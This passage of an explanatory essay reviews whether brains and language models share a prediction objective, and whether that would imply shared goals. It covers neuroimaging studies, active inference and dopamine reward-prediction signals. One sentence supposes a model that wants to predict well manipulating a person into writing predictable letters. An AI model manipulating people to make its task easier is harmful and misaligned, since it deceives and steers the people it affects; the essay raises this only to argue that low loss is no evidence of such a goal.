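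The best evidence comes from words that GPT-2 predicted wrongly. After "our story begins deep in the", for example, its top prediction was "ocean", but the speaker said "rainforest". Activity in the patients' brains carried information about the predicted word before the spoken word began, and about the spoken word afterwards. Activity was also stronger for more surprising words, especially about 400 milliseconds after they began.

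This timing agrees with many earlier studies of the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is usually larger when the word is unexpected. The review *Linguistics and human brain* reports that surprisal reliably predicts brain responses to language, including the N400. But according to *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400 Using Artificial Neural Network Models of Sentence Processing*, surprisal from a modern language model accounts for many human N400 responses but overestimates some and underestimates others.

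The brain may also predict further ahead than a language model is trained to. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech*, analysed fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories. They predicted the scans from GPT-2's activity for the current word, then added its activity for a group of seven later words. The improvement was largest, averaging 23%, when the group ended eight words ahead, or about three seconds later. The distance that gave the largest improvement was longer in frontal and parietal regions than in temporal ones.

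Caucheteux and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to predict both the next word and its own internal activity for the word eight places ahead. Adding the second task improved the match with brain activity in some frontal and parietal regions by slightly more than 2%. If the brain has a prediction objective, it may therefore be rather different from next-word prediction.

### Features that are useful for many tasks

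Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer another explanation of why good predictors match the brain. They took 97 sets of features from language models, translation models and other language programs, and used each set to predict the fMRI responses of five people who listened to about five hours of stories. Feature sets that were better for predicting the next word also predicted the brain responses better, with a correlation of 0.85.

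Antonello and Huth then measured how well each set of features could predict the other 96 sets. This measure of general usefulness had a correlation of 0.86 with brain match, about the same as next-word prediction. They also measured how well each set predicted the features of an English-to-German translation model, and this had a correlation of 0.78 with brain match. None of the five people spoke fluent German, so their brains were unlikely to be translating the stories.

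Features that capture grammar, topic and meaning will help a model predict text, translate and match the brain. All three correlations could therefore be high even if the brain was trained on none of these tasks. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the GLUE result, in which models' skill at other language tasks did not correlate with how well they matched the brain. But GLUE covers only a few specific judgements, and a model can have broadly useful features without scoring well on all of them.

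Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. In the smallest version, which has 12 layers, the last layer was best for predicting the next word, but the ninth matched brain activity best. Using both layers together did not explain significantly more variation in brain activity than using the ninth alone. If parts of the brain represented next-word predictions as GPT-2 does, the last layer should have explained some activity that the ninth did not.

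This is evidence against one form of the prediction hypothesis, but a prediction objective can shape how a system learns even if the system's activity doesn't contain a detailed prediction of the next word. The brain might also predict ideas rather than particular words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but think it is too vague to test until someone specifies what it rules out. They argue that the models would probably match the brain well whether or not the brain predicts, and they do not regard their results as evidence that it doesn't.

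They also caution that the information about upcoming words found in brain activity, as in the studies by Goldstein and Caucheteux, might be a by-product of something other than prediction, such as keeping track of the topic. If a story has mentioned a camera, a tripod and some cookies thrown to a group of animals, a representation of the scene will contain information about the word "monkeys" whether or not the listener is trying to guess it.

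### Holding prediction constant

Another approach is to change how well a model matches brain activity while keeping its predictive ability about the same. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They fine-tuned three versions of GPT-2 on other parts of the chapter, which improved both next-word prediction and the match to brain activity. They also scrambled the words given to the original and fine-tuned models, which removes information that depends on word order but leaves the individual words unchanged.

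The researchers stopped fine-tuning when scrambling reduced next-word performance by about the same amount in the original and fine-tuned models. If scrambling then lowers the original model's brain match by 0.02 and the fine-tuned model's by 0.03 (invented numbers), the extra loss of 0.01 must come from something other than the individual words, which stayed the same, or next-word prediction, which fell equally. The source could be how the words combine.

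Merlin and Toneva found an extra loss of this kind in two language-related regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. The evidence is fairly weak, because the results varied widely among the eight people and the effect shrank in the larger model. The subtraction also works only if brain match rises roughly in proportion to next-word performance. Merlin and Toneva point out that they cannot draw conclusions about the training objective itself, because all the models had learned by predicting words.

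Aw and Toneva (2022), in *Training Language Models to Summarize Narratives Improves Brain Alignment*, changed the objective by further training four language models to summarise chapters of books. The summarising versions matched the brain activity of the same *Harry Potter* readers better than the original models did, although they were no better at language modelling. The improvement appeared only when the models received at least 20 words of context. Training one of the models to summarise news articles brought no substantial improvement, so the stories seem to have mattered more than summarising itself.

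A model can therefore become more similar to the brain without becoming better at predicting words. Prediction may still have been important to begin with, because most of what the four models knew came from their original training.

### Sentence length, word position and other simple features

Some of the evidence for a shared objective also had a more basic problem. Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled their recordings before setting some aside for testing, which is known to inflate scores. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the three datasets from that study in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*

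To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no information about language, only which passage each scan came from and which scans were close together. On the shuffled fMRI data from the passages, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers almost reversed, with the middle layers going from worst to best.

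They then looked for the simplest features that could explain the remaining match. The recordings of people reading passages came from two experiments, so there are two figures for each set of features:

| Features | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variation that they also explain |
|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% and 61% |
| The same, plus a fixed meaning for each word | 81% and 90% |
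| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% and 98% |

Sentence length and position explained nearly all of the match between an untrained GPT-2 XL and brain activity, which undermines the claim that the network's design makes it brain-like before training. In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence explained 82% of what the trained model explained. In the recordings of people listening to stories, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance.

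Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the work to many more models and methods in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge from non-robust methods and overlooked confounds*. They found that simple features, particularly position and the rate at which words arrive, competed with trained language models on the three datasets. How researchers extract a model's activity can also favour some kinds of model over others. Hadidi and colleagues add that many studies avoid these problems.

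In *Open reviews* (2025), Samuel Nastase, one of Goldstein's co-authors, accepts the criticism of shuffling but says it affects certain results from "a particular thread of papers". That seems fair. Antonello and Huth tested their encoding models on separate stories and found a stronger correlation between next-word prediction and brain match than Schrimpf and colleagues had, so shuffling alone doesn't explain the relationship.

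Simple features may not explain the match in every dataset. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that language models might have a much larger advantage over simple features when researchers have many hours of recordings from each person. In the podcast study, Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-2's activity predicted responses at 71 electrodes where a fixed meaning for each word did not. Swapping the model's activity between different uses of the same word made the predictions considerably worse, so the match depended partly on context.

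### Models trained to match the brain less well

If next-word prediction determined how closely a model's representations match brain activity, it should be hard to reduce one without reducing the other. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes an attempt to reduce the brain match in versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama while preserving their ability to predict words. The researchers kept training each model on word prediction and added a component trained to predict brain activity from the model's representations. They reversed the training signal from that component to weaken whatever information in the model helped predict brain activity. They trained a control model the same way but with the brain scans in random order, so there was no real relationship with the brain to remove.

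The researchers kept only the pairs of models in which brain match had dropped significantly but language modelling did not differ significantly. They then used more than 200 datasets to test whether simple classifiers could extract information about grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language from the models' activity. Overall, the models that matched the brain less well scored below the controls more often than above them.

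The overall difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on recordings of people reading *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055). GPT-2's results were inconsistent on recordings of people reading stories from a radio programme, where the procedure had removed less of the brain match. The researchers also trained models to match the brain better. These models beat the controls in every setting, but did worse than the original models in some.

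The researchers conclude that similarity to the brain is important for language competence. A simpler interpretation is that activity in the brain's language regions reflects grammar and meaning, so removing whatever helps predict that activity also removes information about both. This fits Antonello and Huth's account well. It also suggests that models can predict words about equally well but differ in how closely they match the brain, although a small difference in prediction might have gone undetected.

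### The order of processing

Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain*, asked whether brains and language models also process words in a similar order. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record three people as each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. MEG measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and tracks much faster changes than fMRI can. The conference paper covers 17 language models, and a preprint version covers 22.

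Raugel and colleagues tested how well brain activity at each moment before and after a word began predicted the activity of nine layers of a model. Deeper layers best matched the brain at later times. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. Untrained models did not show this pattern.

The order became more brain-like as models grew. In eight models trained on the same data, the correlation rose from 0.44 for the smallest, with 14 million connections, to 0.96 for the largest, with 12 billion. It also rose with more context, from 0.19 when one Llama model received each word alone to 0.93 when it received 1,000 words. Larger models and longer contexts usually improve next-word prediction, but they also improve many other abilities, so these results fit either explanation.

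Raugel and colleagues also split about 270,000 words into four groups by how predictable they were. The correlation was 0.92 for the most predictable words and 0.83 for the least predictable, and further analysis found no significant effect of predictability on the timing. The similar order therefore doesn't depend on the listener being able to guess the word. It might still depend on training to predict words, which nearly all the models had. BERT and a similar model, which learned to fill in missing words, matched the brain about as well overall, but their order was much less similar to the brain's. However, they also had access to later words, which a listener doesn't, so their training objective may not be the reason for the difference.

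*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt a shared prediction objective. Language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but surprisal did not reproduce how the match between model and brain varied across layers. The paper argues that the match may come mainly from stable similarities in how brains and models represent word meanings.

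### Predicting words and learning from prediction

There is good evidence that people predict words as they listen, though how often and in how much detail is less certain. Readers of a transcript can guess many of the upcoming words, activity in listeners' brains carries information about words before they hear them, and unexpected words produce stronger responses. Each result has another possible explanation. For example, the early activity might be a by-product of following the story, and an unexpected word might produce a stronger response because it is harder to fit into the sentence. Prediction more easily explains all the results together, particularly the brain activity that matched words the speaker did not go on to say.

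Researchers have not established that prediction is the brain's learning objective. Language models that are better at prediction do tend to match brain activity more closely, but we would also expect this if prediction were just one good way to learn features that the brain acquires by some other means. The studies of adults also recorded brains that had finished most of their language learning. Antonello and Huth think finding a brain circuit that encodes prediction as an objective of language learning would be strong evidence that the brain has this objective.

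Researchers could also learn more by training the same network on the same text with several different objectives and comparing the results with the brain. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues considered this too expensive to do on a large scale. They also pointed out that engineers have spent years selecting network designs that predict words well, so even a network trained from scratch on another task would have a design chosen partly for prediction.

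## Whether a shared prediction objective would imply shared goals

If the brain's language system and language models both learn by getting better at predicting words, would people and models therefore want the same things?

### Predicting both sides of a quarrel

Suppose Vera and Otto have fallen out over noise, and each writes to the landlord every week. Vera likes music and company, and Otto dislikes both. Someone trains a small language model on an equal number of letters from each. After "On Saturdays this building needs more", Vera usually writes "music" and Otto usually writes "silence". The trained model gives "music" a probability of 0.9 in Vera's letters and "silence" a probability of 0.9 in Otto's, so its loss on each is 0.11.

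Suppose the model were biased towards Vera and gave "silence" a probability of only 0.5 in Otto's letters. Its loss on that word would be 0.69, and its average loss would rise from 0.11 to 0.40. Further training would tend to remove the bias. The best predictor of this quarrel predicts both neighbours equally well. Its loss on the letters would be no lower if the landlord settled the quarrel in either neighbour's favour, because the training objective measures only how well the model predicts what they write.

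Training only adjusts a model's connections so that its predictions improve, which doesn't imply that the model wants to predict well. A system with that goal would have a reason to make the text more predictable, for instance by persuading someone whose letters it predicts to send the same letter every week. The model can't do this in pretraining, because the letters already exist, so training never rewards it for trying. It might acquire such a goal anyway, but a low loss is not evidence that it has.

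Even if people and models both wanted to predict well, they might share few other goals. Two people can be equally keen to know who will win an election and still vote for different parties.

### What the language system leaves to the rest of the brain

People's brains also do much more than process language. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) argue that the brain's language system, a network of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes, understands language only shallowly. It responds when people read, speak or listen to speech, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. Even severe damage to it can leave a person's knowledge of the world intact.

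Casto and colleagues propose that, for deeper understanding, the language system exports information to other systems that model minds, objects and places. The evidence is clearest for thinking about minds. The right temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, responds when people read about what a character believes, even if nobody asks them about it. It also responds to silent films that require the same kind of thinking. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for most of the other systems is weaker, and they don't discuss reward.

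In one of their examples, a person listening to a doctor explain the treatments for a disease will probably process the words more deeply after learning that they have the disease. The words may be as predictable as before, but the listener now has a great deal at stake, and next-word prediction does not explain why the listener cares.

The rest of the brain may also learn by prediction, so the argument should not depend on the language system alone. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a proposal by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that divides the whole brain into two interacting systems, a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem learns from experience, much like a network that starts with random connections. Byrnes estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex and the striatum. The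 steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are largely innate, and one of its functions is to supply the reward signals that guide the learning subsystem.

Byrnes compares people with squirrels. The cortex may learn in a similar way in both, but the human brainstem might reward high social status while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn. Even a squirrel whose cortex predicted very well would not acquire the human desire for status. If Byrnes is right, a language model that learned as the human cortex does would not acquire human goals from that alone.

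Byrnes allows that goals can depend on learning as well as on innate drives from the brainstem. Wanting to get out of debt, for example, also requires a learned understanding of money. The cortex may also have more than one training objective. The Asterisk essayist had earlier proposed that evolution built many specialised objectives that train different parts of it. If so, a language model might share only some of those objectives.

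### When acting is a way of predicting

The best case for inferring shared goals from shared prediction comes from active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others that rejects the separation between predicting and wanting. According to the theory, an animal can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its sensations either by revising the predictions or by acting to make them come true. On this view, a thirsty man's desire for water is a prediction that he is drinking some, and he corrects the error by picking up a glass. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write in *Controlled Optimism* that there is "no essential difference" between desires and predictions.

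If so, two systems with the same prediction objective might seem to share the source of all their goals. But the theory's own mathematics separates the objective from what an agent prefers. An agent compares plans by their expected free energy, G, and favours the plan with the lowest:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity

risk = D_KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P*(o)] = Σ Q(o|π) ln(Q(o|π) / P*(o))

Q(o|π) is the probability the agent gives to outcome o if it follows plan π. P*(o) is the probability of that outcome in the agent's preferred distribution, which describes how it would like things to turn out. The divergence D_KL is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Ambiguity is high when the agent's observations would reveal little about its situation. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) uses a fuller formula that also favours plans likely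 to teach the agent how its world works.

Suppose the man upstairs invites Vera and Otto to another party. Both predict a 90% chance of a loud evening if they go and a 10% chance if they stay home. Vera's preferred distribution gives a loud evening 80% probability, and Otto's gives it 20%. Both can easily tell whether the evening is loud, so ambiguity is zero. Vera's risk if she goes is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04.

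| Plan | Predicted chance of a loud evening | Vera's risk | Otto's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | 90% | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| Stay at home | 10% | 1.15 | 0.04 |

Vera goes and Otto stays at home, although they have the same model of the world and follow the same rule.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe an agent in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can visit a cue that shows which arm has the cheese, but it cannot leave an arm once it enters. An agent that likes cheese visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. Wilson and colleagues point out that an agent that preferred to keep seeing the same thing would go straight into an arm. By the same reasoning, an agent that liked shocks would also visit the cue first, but would then go to the shock.

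A shared prediction objective could explain behaviour such as visiting the cue. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) notes that an agent without preferences chooses the plan it expects to give it the most information. In *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022), an agent with no preference about something is treated as preferring whatever it predicts will happen, so the risk is zero. Two active inference agents could therefore share a kind of curiosity without sharing any other goal.

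Preferences also affect what an agent learns. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to reach the far corner of a grid of nine squares. Some agents also had a preferred square for each step on the way. Every agent with strong step-by-step preferences reached the corner from the eighth attempt onwards. But these agents learned less about the rest of the grid than agents without intermediate goals, which eventually found all six shortest routes. Agents that start with the same model of the world may therefore end up with different models if their preferences differ.

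### The dark room

Critics ask why an animal that tries to avoid surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, cite the philosopher Klein's point that predicting hunger wouldn't necessarily make the animal leave, because predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it. Someone lying in the dark could predict quite accurately that they would get hungrier and then die.

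*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston replies that how surprising a sensation is depends on the animal's model of the world. The formula for surprise is the same as for a language model's loss on a word. Suppose a person's model gives a day of total darkness a probability of 0.001, and a cave animal's gives it 0.9. The surprise is 6.9 for the person and 0.1 for the cave animal, so the person leaves and the cave animal stays. Evolution has given each one prior expectations that determine what it finds surprising.

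In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead that agents leave the room because exploring reduces their prediction errors in the long run. That could explain why someone leaves, but not why Vera then goes to a party and Otto to a library.

### Whether built-in expectations concede the point

Friston's reply may answer the dark-room objection, but it also implies that agents with the same prediction objective can have different goals. The person and the cave animal both minimise surprise, but they seek different places because their prior expectations differ. In the same conversation, Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football stadium that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper picture, and another does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds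 a tartan flag in a back room, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Friston answers that for any environment, one model has the lowest average surprise, and evolution would select it. Two systems that evolved in the same environment might then share goals. Clark objects that many animals live in the same wood but are adapted to it in different ways. A language model's pretraining environment is also very different from a person's environment, since it consists of text and the model cannot starve or freeze in it.

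One could also defend the inference by supposing that agents learn their preferences from what they observe. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum discuss a model by Sajid and colleagues in which an agent comes to prefer the outcomes it encounters most often. Two such agents with the same experiences could end up with the same goals.

Junker and colleagues doubt that people acquire preferences this way. They imagine the agent in an Italian village with one restaurant, where it orders at random and happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. It concludes that it likes spaghetti and eats it every night for the rest of its life. People, by contrast, can often tell from a single bite whether they like a dish. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek the obstacles.

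Supporters of active inference disagree about whether the built-in expectations are desires. Junker and colleagues argue that they are in the version with expected free energy. The usual models store preferences separately from beliefs about the world, so an agent that prefers to see red can learn that everything around it is blue and still prefer red. Wilson, Friston and colleagues also say that active inference keeps beliefs and desires distinct. Van de Cruys, Friston and colleagues think the difference is one of degree. The more confident a prediction is, the more likely the agent is to change the world to fit it. A girl who expects to be brilliant at maths may eventually revise that expectation when she finds that she isn't.

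Sun and Firestone worry that an animal's expectations could be used to explain any behavior, since one could say that people give to charity because they predict that they will. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that the theory makes testable predictions once researchers have specified the animal's body, surroundings and initial expectations. But those details include much of what makes one animal's goals different from another's, so researchers have to specify these differences before the theory can predict what either animal will do. Calling one person's love of music an optimistic prediction rather than a desire doesn't mean that another person shares it.

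### What a predictor of human text acquires

Learning to predict people's writing teaches a model a lot about their goals. Suppose a trumpeter moves in next door to Otto, who has never written about trumpets. A model will better predict the next letter he sends if it represents that he wants quiet, thinks the landlord can provide it, and gets more polite as he gets angrier. Training on the writing of millions of people favors learning many such facts.

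It also becomes disposed to write as those people would. If someone gives the model the heading "From Otto" and has it keep choosing likely next words, it will write a complaint about noise. If software then emails the complaint to the landlord, he may ban trumpets, as he might if Otto had written it. A disposition to write can therefore affect the world much as a goal does.

But this disposition depends on the heading. If someone changes the heading to "From Vera", the same model will ask for a piano, whereas Otto would still want quiet even if he had to write a letter in Vera's name. If there is no heading and Vera wrote 80% of the letters in the training data, a well-trained model will take her side about 80% of the time. That rate reflects how often she wrote, not how much anyone wants music.

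Nearly all writers share some goals, which is the best reason to expect prediction alone to produce some human-like behaviour. Vera and Otto disagree about music, but neither wants the building to burn down, so the model may produce requests for working smoke alarms whichever name is at the top. It could still continue an arsonist's diary convincingly if its training text included enough writing of that kind.

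Developers usually want a model to behave more consistently than this. Further training on people's preferences can make it answer as a helpful assistant would, even when the user writes like Otto.

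## Value and reward-prediction signals in brains and language models

Brains predict both words and rewards. The activity that predicts rewards is closer to motivation than anything in the language system, because it tracks how well things are going for the animal. Some artificial systems learn from rewards in much the same way, and researchers have found similar signals in language models.

### Learning from prediction errors

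Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, explains how an agent can learn the value of a situation, or the total future reward it expects from there, without waiting to see how everything turns out. In temporal-difference learning, the agent compares its prediction at one moment with its prediction at the next, and treats the difference as an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

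V(s) is the value of the situation the agent was in, r is the reward it received there, V(s′) is the value of the situation that followed, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The error, δ, is the reward prediction error. It is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. The agent then corrects the earlier value by a fraction α of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

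Suppose that every morning the garden gate clicks, a woman opens the biscuit tin, a biscuit appears in her hand, and her dog eats it. Eating the biscuit gives a reward of 1. To keep the numbers simple, let γ be 1, let α be 0.5, and let every value start at 0. These are the errors on the first three mornings:

| Morning | From click to tin | From tin to biscuit | From biscuit to eating |
|---|---|---|---|
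| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

On the first morning, only the taste of the biscuit is a surprise. That surprise raises the value of seeing a biscuit to 0.5, so on the second morning the sight of one is itself a pleasant surprise. By the third morning, some of the surprise comes earlier, when the tin is opened.

After many mornings, all three errors shrink to 0 and each situation has a value of 1. Nothing predicts the click, so it is then the only surprise and produces an error of 1. If the woman puts the biscuit back in the tin, the error is 0 − 1, or −1.

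### Dopamine and orbitofrontal neurons

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain behaves much like a reward-prediction error, the difference between the value an animal expected and the value it got. In the experiment, as Jensen describes it, the animal saw a light, pressed a lever and received juice.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020), Botvinick, Wang and colleagues compare recordings of dopamine neurons with the errors of a temporal-difference model and find the same pattern in both. The neurons fire when food arrives unexpectedly. Once a cue predicts the food, they fire at the cue instead, and their firing drops if the food doesn't come. Jensen adds that artificially stimulating dopamine neurons can strongly drive learning, so their firing appears to help cause it.

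Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex track value itself. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from monkeys as they chose between different amounts of two juices. According to Botvinick and colleagues, some neurons tracked the value of the chosen option, others tracked the value of one particular juice, and others tracked which juice the monkey chose. The researchers had to infer these values from the monkeys' choices. For example, if a monkey was equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, they would treat the two offers as equally valuable. Song and others later used reinforcement learning to train a network on a similar task, and found units whose activity closely resembled that of the monkeys' neurons.

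AI research has also given neuroscientists ideas about what to look for. In distributional reinforcement learning, a system learns the range of rewards it might receive as well as the average. Dabney and others proposed in 2020 that dopamine neurons do something similar. This could work if some neurons learn more from good surprises and others from bad ones.

Suppose a dog gets a biscuit on half of all mornings. A neuron that learns equally from good and bad surprises will settle on a value of about 0.5. One that learns three times as much from good surprises will settle on about 0.75, and one with the opposite bias on about 0.25. If the dog got half a biscuit every morning instead, all three would settle on 0.5. The group's values therefore distinguish a gamble from a certain reward, while a single average would be about 0.5 in both cases.

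Dopamine neurons also differ in how strongly their activity reflects future rewards. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes one neuron in a monkey whose activity best fitted a discount factor (γ) of 0.66, and another, in a different part of the midbrain, whose activity best fitted a γ of 0, reflecting only immediate rewards. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports a related pattern in rats, in which dopamine signals in the ventral striatum reflected rewards over a longer time horizon than those in the dorsolateral striatum.

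The discount factor γ describes a preference as well as a way of learning. Given a choice between one biscuit now and two biscuits three steps later, an agent with a γ of 0.9 would wait, because 2 × 0.9³ is 1.46. An agent with a γ of 0.66 would take the single biscuit, because 2 × 0.66³ is 0.57. Both agents want biscuits and learn by the same rule, but they weigh the number of biscuits against the delay differently.

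### The dispute over dopamine

Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine carries a reward prediction error. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that dopamine helps animals learn what causes what. In their model, ANCCR, an animal that receives a reward looks back for cues that tend to come before it, whereas in temporal-difference learning the animal looks forward from a cue and learns what the cue predicts.

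*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* had raised a different problem in an earlier experiment with rats. Researchers used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons while the animals learned about cues. The rats learned to associate each cue with what came after it, even when that was another cue of no value. The extra dopamine did not make the cues valuable, which it should have done if it acted as a reward prediction error.

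Defenders of temporal-difference learning have replied with their own experiments. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian and colleagues taught mice that a cue predicted a reward. When the researchers then gave extra rewards without warning, the mice licked less at the cue and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a second cue announced the extra rewards, the licking and dopamine response to the original cue did not change. Temporal-difference learning can explain these results, because unannounced rewards make the time between cues more valuable. If that time is worth 0.5 and the cue is worth 1, the cue brings an improvement of only 0.5. Qian and colleagues found that ANCCR did not predict these results.

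Supporters of ANCCR answer in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that the mice may have treated the two cues as partly the same. If so, every reward still followed a cue of the same general kind, which would have preserved the original association.

The brain's wiring provides further evidence. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, stimulated neurons in the striatum that connect to dopamine neurons. The dopamine response resembled γV(now) − V(before), the part of the error formula that compares two predictions. During long stimulation, dopamine settled slightly below its usual level, and further below when the stimulation was stronger, as the formula predicts. With a γ of 0.9, a steady value of 1 gives 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, and a steady value of 2 gives −0.2.

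The most recent challenge concerns how fast animals learn. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone predicted sugar water. Mice that waited a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn this, while mice that waited ten minutes needed 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. The usual temporal-difference models let researchers choose the learning rate, so they do not predict this relationship. Burke and colleagues report that a model in which animals look back from rewards predicts it.

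The wiring experiment is good evidence that part of the dopamine system can compare successive predictions, but it does not show that this comparison drives all reward learning. Jensen mentions broader theories in which dopamine also carries errors about other things, such as movement. The outcome of the dispute may not matter much for a question about motivation, because ANCCR and temporal-difference learning both describe how an animal learns about rewards without explaining why certain events are rewarding. Burke and colleagues found the same spacing rule when they replaced sugar water with electric shocks. Mice with gaps three times as long learned to freeze after a third as many shocks.

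### People and macaques

*Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a rare direct comparison of reward prediction error signals in humans and macaques. Both species chose repeatedly between two options, one always rewarded and the other never rewarded, and the researchers occasionally swapped them. The researchers used learning models to estimate the prediction errors on each trial, then used fMRI to map where brain activity varied with these errors.

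They divided the brain into 21 sections and measured how far the two maps overlapped. The Dice score was 0.914. This score is

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A and B are the sets of active sections in each species. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical maps. Another measure, the Jaccard score, divides the number of shared sections by the number active in either species, and it came to 0.842. If both scores count whole sections, they imply that 16 sections were active in both species and three in only one.

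The two maps match closely, but their Dice score of 0.914 is high partly because prediction errors were so widespread. Two maps of this size with randomly placed sections would score about 0.83.

The two species also differed in how often they used the best strategy, which was to switch as soon as an option gave no reward. People did this 96% of the time and macaques 71%. Sang and colleagues attribute the gap to how the brain reads out these signals to make a choice. In both species, activity related to prediction errors helped to predict whether an individual would stay or switch, but the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex contributed about seven times as much to this prediction in people as in macaques. A program could predict the best choice from activity in the corresponding macaque regions with 86% accuracy, compared with about 63% by chance, although the macaques often chose otherwise.

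This is probably a difference in skill rather than in what the two species wanted, since both were presumably trying to get the reward. But the overlap between the maps would not show that they wanted the same reward. Researchers decide what counts as a reward before they calculate the errors, so they could find the same overlap if one species was working for juice and the other for money.

### What the formula leaves open

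Temporal-difference learning does not specify what the reward r should be. Jensen demonstrates the algorithm with an agent on a grid that gets 50 points for reaching a goal, loses 100 for walking off a cliff, and loses 1 for any other step. The agent learns to take the shortest safe path to the goal. If someone swapped the 50 and the −100, the same algorithm would teach the agent to walk off the cliff.

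Vera and Otto could therefore both learn by temporal differences, despite their opposite tastes. If they sat through the same evenings and Otto's rewards were exactly the opposite of Vera's, all his values and prediction errors would be the opposite of hers, but their brains would still follow the same rule. Dopamine neurons and artificial learners match in how they learn value from reward, but this match does not show what any particular learner finds rewarding.

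Value signals can still reveal more about motivation than most similarity scores do, because they have a direction. In the rats that became short of salt, for instance, the dopamine response to the taste of salt changed from a dip to a peak. If a dog's dopamine neurons fire at the sound of the biscuit tin but not at the sound of a drawer, the dog probably expects something good from the tin. Researchers who find such signals in two systems would also have to find out which outcomes drive them in each, in which direction and how strongly, before they could compare what the systems want.

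### Reward signals in a text predictor

Signals like these can develop in a language model even though pretraining gives it no reward for acting. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a simple text game and prompted it to maximise reward. The model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then chose again to earn points. Over 30 rounds, it often found the best route, and its choices fitted a temporal-difference learner better than a learner that used only immediate rewards. Its connections did not change during the game, so it must have learned from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt.

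Demircan and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders, the tool that OpenAI's researchers used to find the toxic persona feature, on the model's activity. Partway through the network, they found a feature that correlated at 0.58 with the errors of a temporal-difference learner. When they switched this feature off, the model played worse and its choices resembled the learner's less. Switching off an unrelated feature did not reduce this resemblance.

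In a second task, the model read a record of another program finding its way across a grid and had to predict the program's next move. Some of the model's features had correlations of 0.75 or more with the program's prediction errors, and switching off four of them made the model's predictions worse. But the rewards belonged to the other program, so the model could represent their value to that program without being motivated by them itself.

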